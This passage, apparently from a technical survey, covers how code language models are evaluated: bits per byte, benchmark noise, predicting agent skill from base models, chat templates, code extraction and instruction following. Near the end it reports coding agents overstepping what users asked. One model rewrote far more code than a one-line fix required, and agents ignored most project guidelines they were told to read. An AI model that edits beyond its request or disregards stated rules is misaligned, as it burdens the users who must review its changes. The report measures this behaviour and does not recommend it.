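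| Token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1/2 | 1 |
| `a` | 1/2 | 1 |
| `+` | 1/8 | 3 |
| `b` | 1/2 | 1 |

The probability of the whole answer is the product, 1/64, which corresponds to 6 bits. Dividing by 12 bytes gives 0.5 bits per byte. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the bit count is also the least space someone with the same model would need to store the text. The plain file takes 96 bits, and this model could shrink it to about 6.

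Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes scores comparable between models with different tokenizers. If another model split the same answer into six tokens and also needed 6 bits in total, it would average 1.0 bits per token instead of 1.5 and seem better, although it predicted the text equally well. Both models would still score 0.5 bits per byte.

In likelihood scoring, the model generates no text, so there are no stop sequences to set and no generated code to run. The evaluator still has to choose a prompt, and the prompt's exact ending still matters.

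### Choosing between small models

Likelihood is mainly used to make decisions during training. A developer comparing two datasets can't afford to train a large model on each, so they usually train a small model on each and choose the dataset that produces the better one. Small models solve so few programming problems that their pass@1 scores are mostly noise.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this problem on 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise*. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar computing power, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. On MBPP, the signal-to-noise ratio for pass@1 was 2.0, so the gap between the best and worst models was only about twice the usual variation in one model's score. With bits per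 byte on MBPP's reference solutions, the ratio rose to 41.8.

The researchers then tested whether a better ratio leads to better decisions. They used models of several sizes trained on 25 collections of text. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the 150-million-parameter models came out in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models, which would happen half the time by chance. They also used small models to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model.

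| Benchmark and metric | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs in the same order | Error in predicting the 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, pass@1 | 2.0 | 68.3% | 23.6% |
| MBPP, bits per byte | 41.8 | 95.3% | 1.0% |
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 6.1 | 74.3% | 9.2% |
| HumanEval, bits per byte | 25.1 | 95.7% | 7.9% |

On MBPP, the small models got 205 of the 300 pairs right with pass@1 and 286 with bits per byte. Bits per byte probably did better because likelihood reflects partial progress. If a model's chance of writing the right program rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, pass@1 stays at roughly zero while the bit count falls by about 10.

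The paper ranks the small and large models by the same metric, so the 95.3% means that rankings by bits per byte at 150 million parameters predict rankings by bits per byte at 1 billion. It doesn't show that the dataset with the better likelihood will produce the model that solves more problems. Testing this directly would be difficult at this scale, because the larger models' pass@1 scores are noisy too.

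Heineman and colleagues also tried averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints. Across all 30 benchmarks, averaging at both sizes raised the accuracy of decisions based on the smallest models, with 60 million parameters, from 68.9% to 71.3%. It made no difference for the code benchmarks when they were scored in bits per byte, but it is still an easy precaution for anyone who has saved the checkpoints.

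### What one reference answer misses

A programming problem has many correct solutions, but the likelihood test scores only the reference answer. For example, suppose model A gives the reference answer to the addition task a probability of 1/64 and spreads another 60/64 over other correct versions, such as `return b + a` or `return sum((a, b))`. Model B gives the reference answer 1/16 and the remaining probability to wrong answers. B scores better on likelihood, with 0.33 bits per byte against A's 0.5 (lower is better), but A would pass the tests about 95% of the time and B about 6%.

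Real models are rarely this lopsided. Models that are good at a language tend to give more probability to most sensible solutions, including the reference, and differences in style partly cancel out over hundreds of problems. The risk is greater when the models were trained on different kinds of code. A model trained on heavily commented programs will give more probability to a comment where the reference has none, and will score worse as a result. Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*: a model that never outputs the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score on any text containing a Z, however capable it was otherwise.

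Averaging over bytes can also hide how well a model predicts the tokens that determine correctness. In the problem about close numbers, the choice between `<` and `<=` determines whether the function follows its docstring, but it is only one token among dozens, and most of the others are easy to predict.

There is some evidence that the two measures disagree in practice. Before their main experiments, Zheng and colleagues compared two model designs on code. One had fewer bits per byte on held-out code, but the two did equally well at generating programs. The disagreement is mild, but it shows that a small gain in bits per byte does not necessarily mean more solved problems. Likelihood is most trustworthy for comparing closely related models, such as checkpoints from one training run or models that differ only in their data. Once models can solve a fair share of the problems, it makes sense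 to report pass@1 alongside likelihood.

### Likelihood on private code

The reference text can come from any file, not just a benchmark, and nobody has to write tasks or tests for it. It can be code that a company has never published, which other developers' models are unlikely to have trained on.

OpenAI uses its own codebase this way. In November 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt this kind of measurement to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. The company released log-perplexity scores for 13 of its base models on a fixed set of held-out internal code. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of each token's probability, averaged over the tokens.

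GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These numbers are easier to grasp as probabilities. GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. (The typical value here is a geometric mean.)

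In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it.

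It is unclear how much this reveals about coding ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models, and a test of the base model can't detect those gains. Mowshowitz also notes that the held-out set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokens after GPT-4, possibly without correcting the scores for it. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the later models look worse than they should. Reporting the scores in bits per byte would have removed this uncertainty.

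Another objection is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their overall progress. Ivanov checked this on 19 open-weight reasoning models by scoring their base models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, correcting for their different tokenizers. The three sets of scores agreed closely, and the choice between them barely affected the results. But among models with equal likelihood, the finished models' scores on a general capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved. Likelihood therefore misses much of the improvement that a suite for ranking finished models has to measure.

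Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, looked at likelihood on a codebase when choosing the base model for its coding agent, Composer 2. The lack of post-training matters less in this case because the model is only a starting point for further training. A team could run the same test on its own repository. The files should be newer than every candidate's training data, and each model should see the same amount of surrounding code. Scores should be in bits per byte, since the candidates will probably use different tokens. The test should leave out automatically generated files and repeated licence notices, because almost any model predicts them well and including them makes differences on human-written code harder to see.

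## Predicting from a base model how well it will work as an agent

A developer with several candidate base models usually can't afford to post-train them all as agents and compare the results, so the developer has to choose using tests of the base models. Many base models score zero on agent benchmarks, which would otherwise be the obvious test.

### Why agent benchmarks fail on base models

An agent scaffold requires each turn to contain a command in an exact format, often JSON, where one missing bracket makes the whole command unreadable. A base model given the transcript of an agent at work may continue it with the next command, commentary or even the computer's reply. NVIDIA researchers measured this in October 2026 for *Before They Can Solve*. When they prompted one base model for a command, 47.9% of its outputs were prose instead, and more than half of those contained an invented tool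 result or user message.

The researchers also ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified without any help. Five solved no tasks, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose post-trained version solves 80.6% of them. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 20.2%, yet its post-trained version ranks fourth of the six. They think this model was more familiar with agent-style text, not better at coding.

### Ordinary code benchmarks as a substitute

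Benchmarks in which the model writes a function or fills in a missing line avoid the format problem. To test whether they predict agent performance, the NVIDIA team ranked ten public base models on each benchmark and compared each ranking with that of their post-trained releases on SWE-bench Verified. Rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

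HumanEval's rank correlation with later agent scores was −0.394 and MBPP's was 0.091, so neither was useful for choosing a checkpoint. LiveCodeBench reached 0.455, the CRUXEval task of predicting a function's output 0.758, and RepoBench 0.830. The researchers point out that MBPP scores covered a narrower range (67.2% to 86.0%) than the later agent scores (38.8% to 80.6%). That can't fully explain MBPP's weak correlation, because RepoBench scores were even closer together (73.2% to 82.8%) and gave the best ranking. The content of the tasks may matter more, since RepoBench and output prediction both depend on understanding existing code, which is a large part of an agent's work.

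*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar problem with general benchmarks. Six models with nearly equal scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. APTBench therefore turns records of successful agent work into questions that a base model can answer. In one type, the model sees a bug report and the first steps of a repair, then chooses the next plan from several options. The correct option is what the agent planned next, and the wrong options are its plans from later steps. Other questions ask the model to write the next command or choose the right patch.

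The NVIDIA team audited 1,682 of APTBench's multiple-choice questions and judged 727 of them (43.2%) invalid, because the marked answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. Among questions about errors during installation, the invalid share was 90.5%. In one question, two options read "I need to run the script again" and only one counted as correct. This can happen because wrong options are taken from later steps, and agents often repeat themselves. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the audit relied on automated review and came from a team proposing an alternative test.

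APTBench's average score on software questions still had a rank correlation of 0.879 with later SWE-bench Verified results for the same ten models. A stronger model can score higher over hundreds of questions even if many of them are faulty, so a good correlation is weak evidence that the questions are sound.

### The decisive step

The NVIDIA team's own method also starts from records of successful agents, but it uses the benchmark's tests to determine which action was right. They replay a recorded run in a fresh copy of the repository and look for what they call the decisive step, the first code change after which the tests pass.

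Suppose an agent fixing Django's username bug searches for the validator, opens the file, corrects the first of the two faulty patterns and then corrects the second. If the tests cover both patterns, they still fail after the first correction and pass after the second, so the second correction is the decisive step. Each base model would receive the record up to just before that step, and three probes would test how it handles the next action.

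The likelihood probe measures a model's bits per byte on the action the recorded agent took. It leaves out the brackets and labels of the tool format, so that unfamiliarity with them does not worsen the model's score.

In the patch-choice probe, the model chooses among four actions, one that made the tests pass and three unsuccessful ones from other models. The harness presents them in four orders and averages the results, so that a bias toward answering "A" cancels out. The model can write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

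In the sampling probe, the model takes over at the decisive step and has up to three steps to finish the repair. The harness runs the tests on each attempt, so any correct fix counts, even if it differs from the recorded action. The base models still needed help with the format, so the harness wrote the opening characters of each command, which raised the share of readable commands from 27% to 50% in a small trial.

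The recorded runs came from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The table gives each probe's rank correlation with the post-trained models' scores.

| Probe | SWE-bench Verified score, using DeepSWE runs | SWE-bench Verified score, using runs on the same benchmark | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score, using DeepSWE runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.964 | 0.915 | 0.833 |
| Patch choice | 0.867 | 0.903 | 0.796 |
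| Sampling, 16 attempts | 0.952 | 0.988 | 0.900 |

Using only the decisive step of the DeepSWE runs helped somewhat, giving 0.964, compared with 0.915 when averaging the likelihood over every step. The sampling probe also separated the models widely. With 16 attempts on DeepSWE, DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model finished 41.7% of the repairs, while the smallest Nemotron model finished 2.5%.

However, all three probes leave out much of an agent's job. By the decisive step, a much stronger agent has already found the right file and worked out most of the problem, so a base model that can finish the repair might still be poor at doing that earlier work itself.

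The sampling probe can also fail silently. One model scored zero when the researchers' server was overloaded, because the harness recorded missing responses as failed attempts. It scored 34.7% on a clean rerun.

### How much ten models can show

Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about −0.8 to 0.3 for HumanEval, 0.4 to 0.96 for RepoBench and 0.85 to 0.99 for the likelihood probe on DeepSWE runs. HumanEval's true correlation with agent performance could therefore be zero or slightly positive, and the likelihood probe may not be a better predictor than RepoBench. The team also tried several versions of each probe on the same ten models, so the best versions may have done well partly by chance.

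A more serious concern is that, in APTBench's own results, a measure of web research predicted SWE-bench Verified rankings as well as the best of the coding probes. The measure counts how many words a model's short answers to Chinese research questions share with the reference answers, and its rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.988. Some of this is probably luck, since it was the best of 19 measures. But the ten models also ranged from 26 billion to well over a trillion parameters, and stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. Ranking such a mixed group is much easier than choosing between two similar checkpoints.

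Each developer had also used its own post-training recipe. To remove this difference, the NVIDIA team gave three of the base models identical further training on 16.8 billion tokens. The resulting models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the same ranking as their public releases. All three probes predicted this ranking when the researchers built them from SWE-Bench Pro runs. With DeepSWE runs, the likelihood and patch-choice probes each ranked one pair in the wrong order. A random guess would rank three models correctly one time in six, so this check is useful but limited.

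*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) comes closer to the decision that developers face within a single training run. The project took a checkpoint every 50,000 training steps, gave each one the same post-training and measured how well it used tools. A formula fitted to checkpoints before step 500,000 tracked the results of later ones. The formula gives each ordinary benchmark its own weight, so it can show when the skills that matter for agents stop improving even if the average score keeps rising. However, a team has to post-train a series of early checkpoints before it can fit the formula. The formula also predicts results on a test of tool calls, which are only a small part of repairing software.

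### Running a base model as an agent

Evaluators can also adapt the scaffold to the base model. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ASAP, released that October. ASAP presents the whole task as a text log for the model to continue, without a chat template. The log opens with the first three steps of a run by an instruction-tuned model, typically spent looking around the repository. The base model then continues on its own, within a limit of 30 steps. If it tries to submit before editing anything, or repeats the same command, the harness gives it one hint.

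Six base models tested this way scored between 4.00% and 39.23% on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the only one also in NVIDIA's unaided test, scored 20.2% without help and 34.2% or 39.2% with ASAP, depending on the scaffold.

The scaffold affected the other models too. Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.9% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 33.0% in OpenHands, while Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 7.4% to 4.0%. The top two models swapped places. The format of the log had an even larger effect. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 4.3% when the log was in JSON and 33.0% when it combined ordinary text with simple tags around the commands. Without the three borrowed steps, the text-and-tags score fell to 24.0%. The researchers avoided longer openings because some began to reveal parts of the gold patch.

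They also used ASAP to track their own 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of base training. Its score rose from 10.15% at the end of the second stage to 27.30% at the end of the third. The third stage was the first to include agent-style data, but it also lengthened the training sequences from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Agent logs are long, so the earlier checkpoint may have failed partly because it couldn't handle their length. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

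According to the logs, the model had mostly learned the tool format before this jump. By the end of the second stage, 97% of its tool calls were valid, but only 36% of its runs produced a patch that the harness could apply. By the end of the third stage, 64% did. The ASAP score also reflected progress that conventional benchmarks did not. Over the last third of the third stage, it rose by 4.35 points, while the average on conventional benchmarks rose by 0.09.

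There is mixed evidence that ASAP predicts how well a base model will work as an agent. Four base models kept their order on SWE-bench Verified after the same light fine-tuning, but the gaps between them changed. Qwen3.5-9B led Qwen3-30B-A3B by 14 points before fine-tuning and by 5 after, so the base scores understated how much the weaker model could learn.

Models with similar base scores can also score very differently after full post-training. In SWE-agent, the base versions of MiMo-V2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 37.7% and 34.2%, but their finished versions scored 74.0% and 49.4%. (NVIDIA's table lists 69.2% for the same finished Qwen model, from a different set-up.) The researchers recommend ASAP mainly for diagnosis, where the logs are more informative than the score. On the 100-task sample, MiMo's base model submitted no patch in a third of its runs, but 63% of the patches it submitted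 were correct. Qwen's base model submitted patches more often, and 44% of them were correct.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The decisive-step probes assume that post-training mostly strengthens behaviour the base model already produces occasionally. If reinforcement learning can add new abilities, tests of the base model could miss some of what the trained agent will be able to do.

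The best-known evidence for the assumption comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems, using pass@k with k reaching the hundreds or more. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. The researchers concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely and had lost some of the rarer ones.

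Yue and colleagues mostly started their mathematics experiments from true base models, but they started one coding experiment from an instruction-tuned model and the other from a model trained on the reasoning of a stronger one. The coding results therefore show what reinforcement learning added to models that already had some post-training. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's reasoning did extend the range of problems a model could solve, so a base model's own samples don't set an upper limit on what post-training as a whole can achieve.

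The replies have been mixed. Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models lost access to more correct solutions through training than they gained. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that reported new abilities after longer training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also supports the view that training can produce new abilities.

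Yue and colleagues had studied single answers and suggested that interaction with an environment might give a different result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this by applying reinforcement learning to an instruction-tuned model and evaluating it on questions that require searching. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained agent solved 81 within 64 attempts and the starting model solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model solved. The researchers present this as an expansion of ability, but the numbers are small. On their mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the agent gained three and lost three. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems is more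 convincing. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned agent did not, and failed only one that the fine-tuned agent solved.

Zhu and colleagues included a coding task in which the model can revise its program over up to ten turns. Their trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. The advantage came mainly from better recovery from errors, not from better individual steps. Faced with the same situation, the trained 4-billion-parameter model wrote the better next program only 46.8% of the time, but this rose to 67.3% when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand.

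The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the repair in about 0.08% of runs, so 64 attempts would probably all fail. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, about 12% of runs succeed, and 64 attempts almost certainly include a success. This would look like a new ability on the test, even though the model could already do each step most of the time. Long agent tasks therefore make it hard to distinguish a new skill from greater reliability, and failure in a few dozen attempts is weak evidence that a base model lacks the skills involved.

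The number of turns allowed can change which model looks better. On the coding task, with eight attempts per problem and all ten turns available, the 8-billion-parameter model in Zhu and colleagues' study solved 56.8% of the problems before agent training and 66.5% after. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 42.8% before training and 31.5% after. Anyone comparing a model before and after agent training should therefore test at the turn limit that users will have, and preferably at a shorter one as well.

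## Testing an instruction-tuned model and comparing it with its base model

Turn limits are one of many settings that can decide which of two related models looks better. Some settings have to differ between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model is trained to respond to requests and usually answers with a mixture of prose and code, so the harness has to extract the program before running the tests. If the harness fails to extract a correct program, the score understates how well the model programs.

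### From a request to a program

Chat templates differ between model families. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five tuned models, which it used to generate training data. Most surround each message with special markers, while DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses only the plain words "User" and "Assistant". With the wrong template, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, or never write the marker that ends its response.

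Some harnesses leave out the chat template. In *How is lm-evaluation-harness run for chat and instruct models?*, a thread on a public leaderboard's forum, winddude asked how the team tested chat models. The team ran them exactly like all the others, for reproducibility, and acknowledged the missing template markers as a known limitation. The harness now has a flag that applies the template. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, the flag also removes the space that normally separates the prompt from the answer, so runs with and without it differ in more than the template.

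Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and test a base model as if it were a chat model. EvalPlus has one prompt for base models and another for chat models, and by default it chooses between them by checking whether the model's files include a chat template. Some base models include a chat template, so EvalPlus tests them in chat mode unless the evaluator sets a flag to force the base prompt.

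Applying the template doesn't always raise the score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy for all six models tested on 200 maths questions. Running a small trial with and without the template and reading the outputs is an easy way to find such problems.

The prompt should also state what the answer must contain. EvalScope's *HumanEval Plus* uses the wording "Your response should only contain the code for this function." The prompt should also give the function's name, because if the tests call `is_valid_username`, a correct function named `check_name` will fail.

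Further instructions help less reliably. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested five system prompts (background instructions that come before the request), each with one more rule than the last, in 360 combinations of model, language, sampling settings and other choices. More detailed prompts did not steadily improve correctness, and adding solved examples sometimes lowered the scores of the larger code models.

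Next, the harness has to extract the code. Chat models usually put code in fenced blocks, which begin and end with a line of three backticks. Suppose a model answers the username request with one block containing the function and a second showing how to call it. A harness that keeps only the last block throws away the function and records a false failure. Keeping only the first block solves this case, but the harness then tests the wrong code when the model notices a bug in its first draft and writes a corrected version. A safer rule is to keep the last block that defines the requested function, along with any imports and helpers from earlier blocks.

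*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) shows how much the method of extracting code from a response can affect the measured results. For one model, 33.10% of the samples were valid code when the harness kept only the last fenced block, but only 0.04% were valid when it parsed the whole response. Most of the failures that remained after extraction were errors in the code itself, since 98.6% of them had an extra closing bracket.

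Models that return code inside JSON sometimes escape the line breaks twice, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) warns that pass rates fall to nearly zero if the harness doesn't correct this. Its harness also records the extraction method used for each answer, so that researchers can separate formatting failures from programming failures. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) describes another useful precaution, keeping the raw response alongside the extracted code. Evaluators should check extraction failures for each model separately, because the rates can differ greatly. In the multiple-choice tests of *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), several models had no parsing failures on some benchmarks, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model had a 98.7% failure rate on one of them.

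Reasoning prompts can change the comparison between two models. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports these scores for two tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models on BigCodeBench, apparently on its subset of 148 hard tasks:

| Prompt | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning prompt | 18.2 | 29.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 14.9 | 31.1 |
| Another reasoning prompt | 28.4 | 29.7 |

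The larger model leads by 16 points with the step-by-step prompt and by about 1 point with the other.

Reasoning also counts toward the output limit, so a model may be cut off before it reaches its final answer. Even a wordy introduction can cause this. In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), a question-answering study, Llama 2 with its chat template often began a formatted answer but was cut off before giving the answer itself. Cut-off outputs made up 53.6% of its errors in one setting and 68.8% in another. The harness should therefore count the outputs that reach the limit. It should also remove the reasoning before extracting the code, since the reasoning may contain discarded drafts.

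### What clean-up hides

Removing an introduction or a closing explanation before scoring does little harm if users will read the answer in a chat window, but it makes the score less relevant to autocomplete, as SAFIM's clean-up does.

Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, measured how much cleaning up a model's output changes its score on infilling tasks. They gave tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models the code before and after a gap, asked for the missing code in an ordinary request, and graded the outputs both raw and cleaned. On SAFIM's Python tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 10.2% raw and 30.2% after clean-up, so about two thirds of its successes depended on the clean-up.

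Clean-up can also turn a correct answer into a failure. In one HumanEval problem, the program must count the even and odd digits in a number. An infilling item based on this problem removes the line that starts the loop over the digits. A model filled the gap with five lines that first dropped any minus sign and then started the loop, and the completed program was correct. But the benchmark's clean-up rule for single-line gaps keeps only one line, in this case `if num < 0:`. This removes the loop, so the program fails the tests.

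Ahmad and colleagues recommend removing only text that repeats the end of the prefix or the start of the suffix. An evaluator can also report the raw score alongside the cleaned one.

### One task as a docstring and as a request

BigCodeBench presents the same 1,140 tasks in two ways. In BigCodeBench-Complete, the model continues a function that starts with a detailed docstring. In BigCodeBench-Instruct, it responds to a short request. An invented task in the same style shows the difference. The completion version might look like this:

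```python
import csv

def task_func(path, column):
    """
    Add up one column of a CSV file that uses semicolons as separators.

    Parameters:
    - path (str): The file to read.
    - column (str): The name of the column.

    Returns:
    - float: The total, rounded to 2 decimals. Blank cells count as 0.

    Example:
    >>> task_func("sales.csv", "price")
    41.5
    """
```

The request might be "Add up one column of a CSV file that uses semicolons as separators, and return the total as a float rounded to 2 decimals. Start with `import csv` and `def task_func(path, column):`."

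The shorter version omits the example and the rule about blank cells. If a test includes a blank cell, the description no longer specifies how to handle it. A careful benchmark writer would keep that rule, but shortening a description always risks omitting something the tests check.

If a developer reports the base model's score on Complete and the tuned model's score on Instruct, the difference reflects the amount of information in the prompt, the chat template and the extraction of code from the response, as well as the tuning. Chang and colleagues' results show how much the version matters, because they ran both versions on the same checkpoints while tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on two public instruction sets, one after the other. The untuned model scored 39.7% on Complete.

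| Training so far | Complete | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the first set | 38.0 | 36.1 |
| All of the first set | 38.2 | 35.1 |
| 20% of the second set | 31.9 | 34.3 |
| All of the second set | 27.9 | 33.3 |

The Complete score starts about 2 points above the Instruct score and ends more than 5 points below it, so no fixed correction could convert one into the other. Comparing the untuned model's Complete score with the final model's Instruct score would suggest a loss of 6 points, but the loss on Complete alone is 12.

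Qwen's own tuned version of this model scored 46.5% on Complete, about 7 points above the base model, so instruction tuning does not always cause the decline shown in the table. The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* gives the 7-billion-parameter base model 45.8%, 6 points more than Chang and colleagues measured. If the report's figure is right, the improvement is less than 1 point, although Qwen's set-up might also have given the tuned model a higher score. Both sources report 51.8% for the 14-billion-parameter base model.

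### Repair and explanation

Both versions of BigCodeBench test whether a model can write new code. *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended HumanEval to code repair and explanation, in Python and five other languages. The resulting benchmark, HumanEvalPack, was an early attempt to test the wider range of requests that a tuned model should handle.

To test repair, the researchers planted a bug by hand in every HumanEval solution in each language. For example, in the problem about numbers that are close together, they removed `abs`, which makes the difference between two numbers positive. The model receives the faulty function and its tests and has to return a working version.

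In the explanation task, the model describes a correct function in words and then rewrites the function from its own description, and tests grade the rewritten code. To prevent copying, the harness deletes any stretch of 20 or more characters that the description shares with the solution. A low score can mean that the description was poor or that the model could not turn a good one back into code.

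| Python tasks, pass@1 | Writing | Repair | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder (base) | 33.6 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| OctoCoder (StarCoder after tuning) | 46.2 | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4 | 86.6 | 47.0 | 64.6 |

StarCoder scored zero for explaining code because it wrote code instead of explanations, and the researchers disqualified any model whose first ten outputs contained no explanation. The zero therefore does not show that it understood none of the code. Comparing StarCoder's and OctoCoder's scores for writing code also mixes the effects of tuning and prompting, since StarCoder continued a docstring while OctoCoder received an explicit instruction.

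HumanEvalPack's problems are too easy for today's strongest models, so it is mainly of historical interest. But grading an explanation by whether someone can rebuild the code from it is still useful, because it avoids judging the prose directly.

### Instructions beyond correct output

A user who asks for a repair usually wants the rest of the code left alone, but HumanEvalPack's tests can't check whether it was. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 BigCodeBench solutions, so the smallest fix was known in advance. In one case where changing a single line was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and added 60, including unrequested checks and conversions, and its version passed the same five tests.

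The researchers measured the share of the function's tokens that each passing repair changed, and subtracted the share that the smallest fix would change. Across 50 model settings, the average excess was 0.195, or roughly a fifth of the function. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess to 0.131 and raised pass@1 by 2.3 points. Some large edits were valid alternative fixes, but in a sample of heavily edited repairs, the researchers judged the extra edits unnecessary in 82.3% of the clear cases.

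Explicit rules about style or forbidden constructs are easier to check. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), originally titled "Vibe Checker", started from more than 800 rules in Ruff, a Python style checker, and arrived at 30 instructions that software can verify. These include limits on line length and on the number of branches in a function, and a requirement to use a particular library for file paths. A language model chose five suitable instructions for each task in BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, and the researchers tested 31 models.

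Claude 4 Opus followed a single instruction on 88.8% of the BigCodeBench tasks. Given five in one prompt, it followed all of them on 46.75%, the best result of any model tested. If it had followed each instruction independently 88.8% of the time, it would have followed all five on about 55% of the tasks, so most of the drop comes from having more chances to fail. On LiveCodeBench, the best result with five instructions in one prompt was 40.95%, by GPT-5. When the models received the instructions one at a time and could revise their code, GPT-5 reached 48.5% on BigCodeBench and 50.1% on LiveCodeBench.

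Adding five instructions also reduced average pass@1 by 5.85% of its original value on BigCodeBench and 6.61% on LiveCodeBench. For a model that starts at 50%, that is a loss of about 3 percentage points. The effect varied between models, and Claude 4 Opus's BigCodeBench score rose slightly when it received all five instructions at once.

Zhong and colleagues also compared these results with models' ratings based on more than 800,000 user votes on coding answers. A weighted mix of correctness and instruction following matched the ratings better than either measure alone. The researchers chose the weights using the same ratings, which weakens this evidence, because the best mix can never match them worse than the better measure alone. Measured on the BigCodeBench tasks, instruction following agreed with users' rankings of the models better than correctness did, but correctness agreed better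 when both were measured on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench.

Other benchmarks cover different kinds of rules. *CIFE* (2025) includes constraints on security, performance and reproducibility, such as setting a random seed. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) spreads required and forbidden words, length limits and layout rules over several turns. *Harness-IF* (2026) varies whether the rule appears in a system prompt, a project file or a tool description. Some rules have no automatic check. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) uses software to check indentation but another language model to judge readability.

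Real projects have many such rules, often scattered over several documents. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the contributor guidelines of 12 projects into 823 automatic checks and applied them to agents working on 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. The prompt included the location of the guidelines, and the agents were asked to read them first, but they searched for the rules in only 28.9% of runs. Putting the rules in a local file improved compliance by an average of 8.75 points. Some recorded violations may come from faulty checks, since human reviewers rejected about 13% of the checks in a sample.

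*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found a similar rate in real work. In 6,541 commits by coding agents, average compliance with the projects' written instructions was 59.8%. Most instructions were either always or never followed, so the average describes few of them well. A suite that reports results for each instruction would show this pattern.

### The instruction-tuning tax

The tests so far mostly measure what tuning adds. In a June 2026 study, Chang and colleagues also measured what it can take away, which they call the "instruction-tuning tax". They compared the base and tuned versions of four Qwen2.5-Coder and three DeepSeek-Coder models. Both versions received the same plain prompts without a chat template.

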